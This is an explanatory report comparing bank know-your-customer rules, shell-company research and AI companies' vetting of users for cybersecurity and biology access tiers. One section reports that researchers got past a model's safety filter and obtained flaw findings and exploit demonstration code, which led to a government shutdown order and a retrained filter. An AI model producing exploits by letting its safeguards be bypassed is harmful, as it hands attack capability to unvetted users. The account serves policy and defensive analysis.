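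Larkfield must still tell its bank who owns it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* stresses that banks still have a duty to collect this information, though FinCEN has relaxed that duty as well. Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's owners each time the company opened another account. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, the bank now has to do so only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's risk procedures call for it.

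WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes this change because it sees little value in repeatedly asking a customer the same questions. Asking again adds little if Larkfield opens three accounts in a month, but it matters if Farah sells her 30% to a stranger in the second year and Larkfield then opens a new account for its tractor business. Under the old rule, the bank would have asked again and, if Helen answered honestly, learned about the stranger. Now it may go on believing that Farah owns the stake until something prompts it to ask. The EU instead requires banks to update their information at least once a year for high-risk customers and at least every five years for the rest.

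On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed writing the February relief into the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Congress had ordered a revision of the rule in 2020, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026), but two other parts of the proposal follow a 2026 executive order by President Trump. One would confirm that a bank may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work if other risk factors justify it. The other would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority gives individual taxpayer identification numbers to people who can't get Social Security numbers. Both changes concern what the bank learns about the people on Helen's form and wouldn't help it discover that somebody is missing.

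### Sanctions and the purpose of the account

The bank has to compare Larkfield's name with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. Banks also screen customers and their owners against sanctions lists, under separate laws. This screening can miss owners the bank hasn't identified. The EU regulation requires a bank to find out whether sanctioned people together hold more than half of a customer. Three sanctioned people with 24% each would hold 72%, but none would reach the 25% at which the bank has to name an owner. A European bank must also understand the customer's ownership structure as a whole, so a careful bank would ask who holds the smaller stakes.

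Next, the bank asks what the account is for. The EU regulation is more specific about this than the American rules. Under the regulation, the bank should find out, where necessary, the economic reason for the account, how much money the customer expects to move, where it comes from, where it is going, and what the customer does for a living.

Helen might reply that Larkfield expects to receive about $400,000 a month from four tractor dealers in Kenya and to pay most of it to two tile factories in Spain. This answer is more useful than "international trade" because it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

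### The rating and what it changes

The bank now estimates how likely Larkfield is to launder money and gives it a rating. Banks commonly use something like low, standard and high, although the law doesn't prescribe a scale. They decide how much checking each customer gets according to its risk, which is what regulators mean by a *risk-based approach*. The EU regulation requires an individual analysis of each customer, and the bank must be able to show its supervisor that its measures fit the risks it has found. For an EU bank, the rating will change the work roughly as follows:

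| | Low risk | Standard | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | May wait up to 60 days | Normally before the relationship begins | Normally before the relationship begins |
| Purpose of the account | Ask less, or infer it from the transactions | Ask for reasons, amounts and origin of funds as needed | May also ask for the source of the owners' wealth and the reasons for particular payments |
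| Approval | Ordinary staff | Ordinary staff | May need senior management |
| Update the file | Less often, but at least every five years | At least every five years | At least every year |
| Watch transactions | May be less frequent or detailed | Continuing | More frequent, with chosen patterns examined further |

The bank chooses among the high-risk measures according to the risk it sees, but for some customers the rules prescribe them. If a customer or one of its beneficial owners is a *politically exposed person*, meaning someone in a prominent public post, senior management has to approve the account. The bank also has to establish where the person's wealth and the money in the account came from, and monitor the relationship more closely. The same rules apply to the official's family and close associates, because a corrupt official may well collect bribes through them. When the official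 leaves office, the bank must keep extra measures in place for at least 12 months, and for longer if the risk remains.

Suppose Dana is deputy transport minister in Kenya, where Larkfield sells its tractors. A bank in Rotterdam would have to name her, find out about her post and treat Larkfield as high-risk. Because she owns only 24%, the New Jersey bank has no duty to name her. Unless it learns of her another way, it might follow its procedures properly, give Larkfield a standard rating and miss the most important fact about the customer. A mistake about ownership carries over into the rating and every later check that depends on it.

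### Does the risk-based approach work?

Banks have too many customers to investigate them all thoroughly, so it makes sense to spend more time on some than on others. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, predicted that more flexibility would make customer checks more effective (FDIC, 2026). He may be right if the ratings correctly identify higher-risk customers.

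A hypothetical bank has 1,000 business customers, 20 of them criminals, and 1,000 hours to check them all. If it spends an hour on each customer, and an hour is enough to expose a criminal 10% of the time, it should expect to expose two of the 20.

Now it rates 100 customers as high-risk and spends five hours on each of them. That leaves 500 hours for the other 900, or about 33 minutes each. If the chance of exposing a criminal rises in proportion to the time spent, it is 50% in the high-risk group and about 5.6% in the rest. The result then depends on where the criminals are:

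| Criminals rated high-risk | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 6.4 |
| 2 of 20, as if the bank had rated at random | 2.0 |
| None | 1.1 |

In principle, a rating needs to be only slightly better than chance to beat treating every customer alike. In practice it would have to be somewhat better than that, because the fifth hour of an investigation probably turns up less than the first. But if criminals know what earns a high-risk rating and can avoid it, the bank does worse than if it had never rated anyone, because it has moved its staff away from those criminals.

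Criminals can avoid some risk factors more easily than others. The bank can check where Larkfield is registered and how long it has existed, and it can search for news about the owners it knows of. It can ask for invoices or bank statements to support the story about tractors. But at the start it relies mostly on Helen for some of the most important facts: what Larkfield trades in, how much money it will move, which countries it will deal with and who its owners are. A launderer who has opened accounts before will know which answers lead to further questions.

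The EU regulation bars a bank from using the lighter checks if it doubts what the customer has told it or if the customer's transactions no longer look low-risk, but both safeguards depend on the bank first noticing something wrong.

### Relying on another firm's check

Larkfield may already have an account with a stockbroker that has checked its identity and its owners. An American bank can rely on those checks instead of repeating them, on three conditions. The reliance must be reasonable in the circumstances. The broker must be supervised by a federal regulator and required to run an anti-money-laundering programme. It must also sign a contract promising to certify every year that it has put the programme in place and will carry out the checks the bank needs.

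The EU regulation allows a bank to rely on another regulated firm to identify the customer and its owners and to establish the purpose of the account, but not for ongoing monitoring. The other firm must supply copies of its evidence within five working days of a request. The bank generally can't rely on firms in countries the EU has identified as having weak controls.

Under the EU rules, a bank that relies on someone else's check keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it, so the bank is responsible if the broker never looked at Goran's passport. The American regulations contain no equivalent sentence. They let a bank rely on someone else's check if it meets the three conditions, which suggests that the bank has then done its duty even if the broker was careless. The EU rules give the bank a stronger reason to look at the broker's evidence before accepting it.

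A bank may also hire a contractor to do some of the work, such as comparing customers' faces with their passport photos. In the EU, the bank stays fully liable for what the contractor does or fails to do, and the bank must itself decide whether to accept a customer and what risk rating to assign.

These rules bear on the proposal by Feldman and colleagues that universities and laboratories should vouch for the people who use biological AI models. A bank may rely on a broker because a regulator supervises the broker's checks and can punish it for careless ones. A university may know its researchers far better than a broker knows its clients, but no comparable regulator inspects how it vouches for them. The proposal would have to rely on the threat of losing access to deter careless vouching.

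### What the bank can see later

Once the account is open, the bank can check what Helen said against Larkfield's payments. If $400,000 arrives each month from Kenyan dealers and most of it goes to Spanish tile factories, the payments match what she said. If $2 million arrives in the fourth month from a company she never mentioned and leaves the same afternoon, the bank has reason to ask questions. Unlike the maker of a jig grinder, the bank doesn't have to wait for an official to visit the customer.

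The bank's continuing view of a customer's transactions is the best answer to the worry that ratings depend on the customer's word, because even a lie the bank believes limits what the customer can do later. A launderer who claims small volumes to get a low rating has to keep them small or risk attracting attention. One who wants to move $2 million a month has to declare a business that could plausibly earn that much and be ready to answer questions about it.

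The profile limits some customers much less than others. A launderer can choose a business whose honest payments look much like laundering, such as import-export, where large, irregular sums from abroad are normal. The launderer can also divide the money among several banks, so that each sees only a modest part of it. When a payment comes through a foreign bank, the American bank may know little about who sent it. The bank also doesn't see the goods being sold. If a Kenyan dealer pays $90,000 for a tractor worth $9,000, the payment fits Larkfield's profile, and only someone who knows the price of used tractors would notice the problem.

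## How AI companies vet customers now

Penetration testers break into computer networks with the owners' permission to find weak points before criminals do. A tester and a criminal may ask an AI model in the same words for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the model can't verify which of them has permission. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore refuse many of these requests from ordinary customers and allow more of them from customers who pass extra checks.

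### From an email address to a passport

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide to its cybersecurity tiers, creating an account is free and requires no billing information. Anthropic may at first know little more than an email address. A paid plan adds a payment method, and a bank has usually checked the person who pays, though someone else may be using the account. Anthropic does not offer its cybersecurity tiers on the free plan, and OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan.

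Both companies turn some customers away because of where they are. OpenAI doesn't offer its cybersecurity programme in every region. Anthropic bars companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran from its commercial services, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that some had gained access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

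This threshold is looser than the one banks use. A Singapore firm that is exactly half Chinese-owned stays eligible, whereas an American bank would have to identify anyone who owned a quarter of it. An ownership limit also works only if the AI company learns who the owners are. Anthropic tells organisations applying to its cybersecurity tiers to have their legal name, address and registration number ready, but doesn't mention their owners.

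The next check is a government-issued photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to pass it to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks on the platform. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images for Anthropic. Users must present the physical document, since Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. This is stricter than the American rules for banks, which let them verify a company's owners from a photocopied passport.

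A selfie that matches a passport shows only that the passport holder was present when somebody opened or upgraded the account. Someone else may use the account later, because people buy and sell verified accounts.

OpenAI also tries to tie the account to a physical object. Since October 2026, individuals in its cybersecurity programme have needed a hardware security key, a small device that holds a sign-in credential nobody can copy off it. But they can also keep other passkeys, including ones saved on a phone or in a password manager, so the key does more to prevent account theft than account sharing.

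### The cybersecurity tiers

Both companies sort approved customers into tiers. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak and introduced the Blue and Red tiers alongside a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported. By early December 2026 the tiers stood as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
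|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
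| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals from some models, generally not the newest |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations, with separate approval | A newer specialised model |

The companies restrict different things in their lowest tiers. Anthropic gives every tier the same recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but varies the safeguards by tier. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue customers and relaxes them only for Red. OpenAI's choice limits the damage if a dishonest customer passes the easier check, but it leaves an honest independent researcher with a weaker tool.

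Defense Access has the easier check. An individual verifies their identity, describes their security work and accepts the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has recently slowed reviews. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of the application.

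Anthropic requires a testing firm applying for Red Team Access to show that it does such testing. One strong proof is enough, such as accreditation from a recognised testing body or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such a proof needs four weaker ones: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference, report or statement of work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

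Passing an examination or getting credit for finding a real flaw is a better test than asking an importer what it imports, because it takes skill and time. But a criminal who breaks into networks for a living may also have that skill, so passing the test doesn't show what an applicant intends to do with it.

OpenAI gives less detail about the evidence it wants from organisations. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check, which Persona runs by contacting the person named on the application. OpenAI then checks for itself whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, and paying more does not guarantee approval.

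### What the companies take on trust

Much of the vetting relies on applicants' own statements. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have certain security controls, including background checks for the higher tiers. In-house and government red teams must confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves each test in advance. That approval separates a tester from a criminal, but neither company's published terms provide for asking the system's owner about it. The vetter mostly has to take the applicant's word, much as a bank takes a manager's word for who owns a company.

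OpenAI requires organisations to warrant that their application is true and to report any material change, so a false answer is a breach of contract. A foreign buyer who signs an end-user statement takes on much the same duty. If somebody uses an organisation's credentials in violation of the terms, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties. This gives an established firm a reason to guard its credentials, but gives none to a criminal whose company was set up for the crime and has no assets to lose.

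By default, approval covers only the customer's own security work. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or pass other people's requests through it. Anthropic has a separate application for firms that want to serve clients. These firms may have their staff run the model and give clients finished reports, or they may offer a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic isn't yet accepting products whose users can write their own prompts. A relay service, which forwards strangers' requests through its own account, would break both companies' rules.

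An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed, among its reasons for refusing an organisation, the risk that it might divert the capabilities or that a government might compel it to give access. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are closer to those of export end-use checks than to those of bank customer checks. OpenAI has instead created a separate tier for approved government missions, restricted to defensive work.

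After approval, Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default it also requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the tiers without data retention, but Anthropic then gives up part of the advantage a hosted service has over an exported machine. OpenAI treats data retention separately from Daybreak approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts requests from programs only if they come from approved network addresses, which should make a stolen credential harder to use elsewhere.

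Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on vetting alone. Anthropic bans some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, in every tier, and approved customers still have some requests refused. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards.

### Access for biologists

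OpenAI offers its biology tiers only to organisations. This suits the field because few individuals have a private virology laboratory, whereas many security researchers work independently. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must suit the institution's mission.

OpenAI also asks about the risk of a dishonest employee, which a check on the institution would miss. The terms call for channels to report misconduct, controls such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI is delegating part of the vetting to the customer, which knows its own staff better than OpenAI does.

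That tier covers OpenAI's general models. OpenAI released its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026 as a preview for selected businesses. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve it for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security. In September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

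A third arrangement, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives selected institutions more detailed answers on research that could also cause harm. OpenAI still blocks anything associated with making a weapon, so a customer who wanted to make one would have to get past a filter as well as the vetting.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers don't relax its biology safeguards at all, so a penetration tester's approval is no use to someone designing a pathogen.

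### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic thus controlled the same abilities by filtering requests to Fable and by choosing who could use Mythos.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any foreign person's access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

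The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

Anthropic's ID check would not have shown which users were foreign persons, even if every user had passed it. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which generally don't state the holder's nationality. A foreign passport wouldn't be enough either, because the export rules don't count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. To block only the users covered by such an order, a company would also have to ask about immigration status. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality.

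Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company argued the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tried, including a much smaller one of its own, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it. The company also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

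Outsiders disagreed about the motive for the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, placed the order in the context of a long quarrel between Anthropic and the Trump administration, which had declared the company a supply chain risk in March. Some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was.

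Whatever the motive, the remedy did not fit the stated problem well. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could, while a Canadian engineer with no interest in hacking lost access.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the requirement for Fable 5. Four days later it withdrew the requirement for both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

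By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The resolution did not require Anthropic to learn its users' nationality. Fable got a better filter instead of a customer check. Mythos customers were still checked, and the government now had a role in choosing them.

Both approaches have continued. The US government now helps review every application for Specialized Access. But an individual with a photo ID can apply for Defense Access and may get an answer in two days. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic still accepted a driving licence as proof of identity. Defense Access includes newer Mythos models than the one Commerce had restricted.

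### Is remote access an export?

A jig grinder that the Ohio company ships to Malaysia crosses a border. Commerce's letter also treated the use of Fable by somebody in Malaysia as an export, even though the model stays on a server and only text travels.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the claim was new. BIS issued advisory opinions on cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The industry concluded from them that letting a foreigner use a program remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the source code or underlying technology. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have given BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

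Commerce also had to show that the law covered what it was controlling. The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify such an item, and Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the second power applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, and Commerce used it to require a licence for people from every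 foreign country.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used private letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a wider rule. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, so the court may never decide whether it had. The export controls that BIS issued in November 2026 also cover some remote access, but they apply to computing power in foreign data centres, not to finished models.

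For now, an AI company can't rule out that the government has the power to issue another such letter. The objections look strong in theory, but Anthropic complied within hours even though it disagreed, and most companies in its position would probably do the same.

### Three proposals borrowed from banks

The current programmes are largely the companies' own inventions. Researchers and officials have also proposed schemes that copy banking more directly:

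| Proposal | What it copies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Identifying clients, keeping records and reporting high-risk clients | Clients who use little computing power |
| Commerce Department draft rule, 2024 | Verifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners | Americans, and people who only use finished models |
| Feldman and colleagues, 2026 | Identifying users, recording their purpose and watching their conduct | A regulator, and users without an institution |

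Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 proposal for firms that rent out computing power called for the government to set a threshold high enough to cover only the developers of the most advanced models, and to adjust it as the technology changed. For clients above the threshold, providers would have to verify who they were, keep records and report high-risk ones to the authorities. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can cut off a single client at any time.

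A threshold based on computing power spares small customers the paperwork, as the risk-based approach does in banking. It works for training a model, which takes enormous computing power, but it would not catch an intruder who asks a finished model for one exploit, because a single answer takes very little.

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run similar checks. They would have had to report one specific event, a foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, but the draft had no general equivalent of the suspicious activity report.

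Commerce took comments on the rule until April 2024 but had not finished it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The identification duties rested on an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 and did not revoke at the same time. The November 2026 controls on foreign data centres cover some of the same activity through export law, under which the vetter checks whether a transaction needs a licence.

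The biological scheme from Feldman and colleagues comes closest to what AI companies now do. In the first tier, a research institution vouches for the user. In the second, software checks the model's outputs for similarity to known dangerous sequences and for worrying functions. The third tracks each user's conduct over time, because a single request outside the user's declared field may come from curiosity, but forty in a month would call for an explanation.

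Laboratories could adopt the scheme soon because it would need no new law, but no regulator would check their vouching. OpenAI's biology tier has a similar weakness because it relies on the institution to supervise its own people, although the contract does set out what that supervision should include.

Anthropic already uses a simple form of vouching in a subscription plan for scientists. It verifies the principal investigator, who runs the laboratory, and the investigator can then add other researchers. This plan is less dangerous than one that gives access to AI help with risky biology. If the same arrangement controlled that access, its safety would depend on how well the investigator knew each new member of the lab.

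## Shell companies and hidden owners

If BIS put the Malaysian aircraft-parts factory on the Entity List for sending its jig grinder to Russia, the factory's owner could register a new company, Selat Components, within days for a few hundred dollars, with an accountant as its director. Selat could then order another grinder from Ohio. The exporter would look it up and find a real company with a registration number and a director, none of them on any government list. Everything Selat wrote about itself might be true, but it would leave out the owner.

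Selat is a shell company, a legal entity that does no real business. Most shell companies are lawful, and people use them for ordinary purposes such as holding shares in other firms. They become dangerous when nobody can trace them to a person. The accountant is a *nominee*, a paid stand-in. His passport is genuine, so checking it more closely won't help the exporter. A professional nominee may be the director of hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them.

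In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, recounts that a New Zealand shell company had leased the plane and that there was no record of who controlled the company. New Zealand law required a company to name only one director, and this company had named a stand-in called Lu Zhang. When Findley and colleagues later wrote a book about their research, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

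Shell companies are also common in corruption. Sharman cites a 2011 review of 213 large corruption cases, of which 150 involved shell companies or, less often, trusts. But the review could include only cases that had come to light, so it can't show how often hidden owners go undetected.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

Most people who want a shell company buy it from a formation firm, which files the papers and pays the fees. Under the international standard, authorities must be able to find out who owns a company. In practice, this often depends on whether the formation firm asked who the owner was. Around 2010 and 2011, Findley and colleagues tested whether these firms asked.

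The researchers searched Google for formation firms and business lawyers in every country and found 3,773, nearly half of them American. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to firms in 182 countries. In each email, the consultant said he wanted a company to pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm would need.

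The researchers varied the customer described in the emails and assigned the versions to firms at random, so that differences in the answers would come from the email and not from the kind of firm. The low-risk customer lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. The corruption-risk customer lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Some other emails included an offer to pay extra for confidentiality or a reminder of the international rules.

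A firm passed the test if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 48% of replies, the firm neither asked for certified papers nor turned the customer away, including 22% in which it asked for no identification at all. One firm told a terrorism-risk customer that it could form his company anonymously "for an extra $25".

Most emails, though, got no reply. Of all emails sent, 8.4% in the international sample and 9.2% in a separate American one drew an offer of a company without identification. The researchers converted these rates into a *Dodgy Shopping Count*, the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get such an offer. The count is one divided by the rate, so 8.4% gives about 12.

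Requiring an average of about 12 emails to get one offer provides little protection. If each email has an independent 8.4% chance of success, a customer who writes to 12 firms has a 65% chance of at least one offer. Writing to 25 firms takes an afternoon and raises the chance to 89%. The customer needs only one company, so it doesn't matter to him that most firms would have refused or ignored him.

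The researchers sent the firms that had not replied a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than nine in ten ignored that too, so caution does not explain most of the silence either.

### How firms reacted to suspicious customers

These are the results for four kinds of customer in the international sample:

| Customer | Emails | Firms that replied | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Asked for certified ID, among firms that replied |
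|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 55% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 46% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 42% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 50% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |

The corruption cues made almost no difference to the chance of getting an anonymous company. The customer from Uzbekistan would have needed to approach 11.3 firms on average to be offered one, compared with 11.5 for the Swede. The terrorism cues raised the average to 18.5 firms, so some firms noticed them. But at that rate, even that customer would have a 75% chance of an offer after 25 emails.

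Findley and colleagues also concluded that firms which answered the corruption-risk customer were less likely to demand certified papers, which would mean that suspicion made them less strict. The last column doesn't support this. Demands for certified papers fell from 18.9% to 15.2% of all emails mainly because fewer firms replied, and the rate among those that replied was nearly the same. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, since firms that answer a suspicious email may differ from those that answer an innocent one. Still, the most likely explanation is that some firms avoided the customer and the rest treated him like anyone else.

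The finding about bribes is also weaker than it first appears. Firms were less likely to demand certified papers from customers who offered extra money, which the researchers took as a sign that firms will break the rules for a price. But firms were also less likely to offer these customers a company without asking for any identification, though that difference was not statistically significant. The money may have persuaded some firms to accept poorer papers, but it didn't make anonymous companies easier to find.

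Reminding firms of the rules had little effect except when the email told American firms that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforced disclosure. In that case, the share of emails that drew an offer without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. The firms probably knew the rules already and cared more about who might enforce them.

The differences between countries surprised the researchers most. To get an anonymous company, a customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and fewer than eight in rich ones. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered one. Among American firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Firms in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the worst.

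Findley and colleagues attribute much of this to licensing. Several countries that regulated company formation firms had nearly perfect results, while the United States did not regulate them. Poor countries also did better than rich ones, so the cost of enforcement can't be the main obstacle.

### What an offer by email proves

The researchers didn't buy any companies, because signing the papers in a false name would have been a crime. A firm that offered in writing to sell a company without identification might still have asked for a passport once the customer paid.

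A few people have gone further and bought a shell company. According to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, a journalist from NPR, the American public radio network, set up one company in Belize and another in Delaware in 2012. The firm that set up the Belize company followed the identification rule, while the firm that set up the Delaware company asked no questions. These purchases fit the pattern in the emails, but two are too few to confirm a rate.

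The experiment may also have underestimated what a competent criminal could get. One American firm told the terrorism-risk customer that having a local person put their name on the company and set up its bank accounts would cost at least $5,000 a month. It added that using a Google email address marked him as a poser, and invited him to send "a serious proposal". A criminal who could pay that much, or who had a lawyer to introduce him, might do better than a stranger writing from a free email account with deliberate spelling mistakes.

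A shell company is also useful only if others will do business with it. Selat still needs a bank to open an account and an exporter to sell it a grinder. The emails can't show how either would respond, or how many criminals buy shell companies.

### The repeat, and a test on banks

The researchers ran the experiment again in 2020 and 2021. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the first round with about 5,400 new emails:

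| Outcome, as a share of emails | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for some ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10, so anonymous companies had become slightly easier to find. But firms also refused more customers, and the two groups of firms differed because the researchers had searched harder the second time and some firms had closed while others had opened. The researchers call their conclusions tentative. The figures are better evidence against a large improvement than for a decline.

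The same paper compared results from the first round with a score for how strict each jurisdiction's rules were in 2010. Firms in stricter jurisdictions were more compliant, which suggests that good laws help, but the score accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The United States stood out because its firms were much less compliant than its laws would suggest.

Regulators supervise banks closely and have fined some of them billions of dollars, so banks might check customers better than formation firms do. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, tested this by registering real companies in places including Australia, the British Virgin Islands and Papua New Guinea, and setting up a trust in Pakistan. Their assistants sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks asking to open an account, and 22.7% of the emails got a reply. The researchers randomly varied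 the company's home jurisdiction, its turnover and what it said about the rules. In some emails, the company said its owner would not reveal his identity.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, had asked 116 scholars to predict the results. The scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk, but the banks mostly didn't. They were more likely to refuse or ignore a company with a secretive owner or a connection to Pakistan, but they didn't ask risky customers for better proof of identity. It also made no difference whether the company had a turnover of $500,000 or $30 million. The researchers suggest that banks were following set routines rather than weighing risk or reward.

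This is a poor result for the risk-based approach, but a first email tests only part of the approach. A bank might reasonably send everyone the same list of documents and look harder at risky customers once the documents arrive.

When banks and formation firms replied asking for identity documents, about a third of the replies did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's, so the assistant who wrote the email could apparently have sent her own passport. A bank that made the same mistake with Selat would check the accountant's passport, find it genuine and open the account.

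### Would a register of owners help?

A vetter that doesn't trust a customer's account of its ownership could look up the owner. Banks in the EU will soon have to do this, but the United States has exempted its own companies from reporting their owners since 2025.

The Treasury defended the exemption as relief for small businesses. This is a reasonable argument, because millions of honest firms would have had to file reports, while criminals could have lied on theirs. When Findley, Gullo and colleagues wrote in 2022, Britain required owners to declare themselves on its register but didn't require proof. One entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Several governments introduced registers between the two rounds of the experiment, but the results didn't visibly improve. That isn't strong evidence against registers, because the researchers counted only whether a firm asked for identity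 documents, and a register could have helped the police without affecting that count.

Ownership registers can be useful even if some people lie on them. Prosecutors can bring charges over a false entry, and investigators don't have to track down the firm that set up the company, which may be abroad or may never have asked who the owner was.

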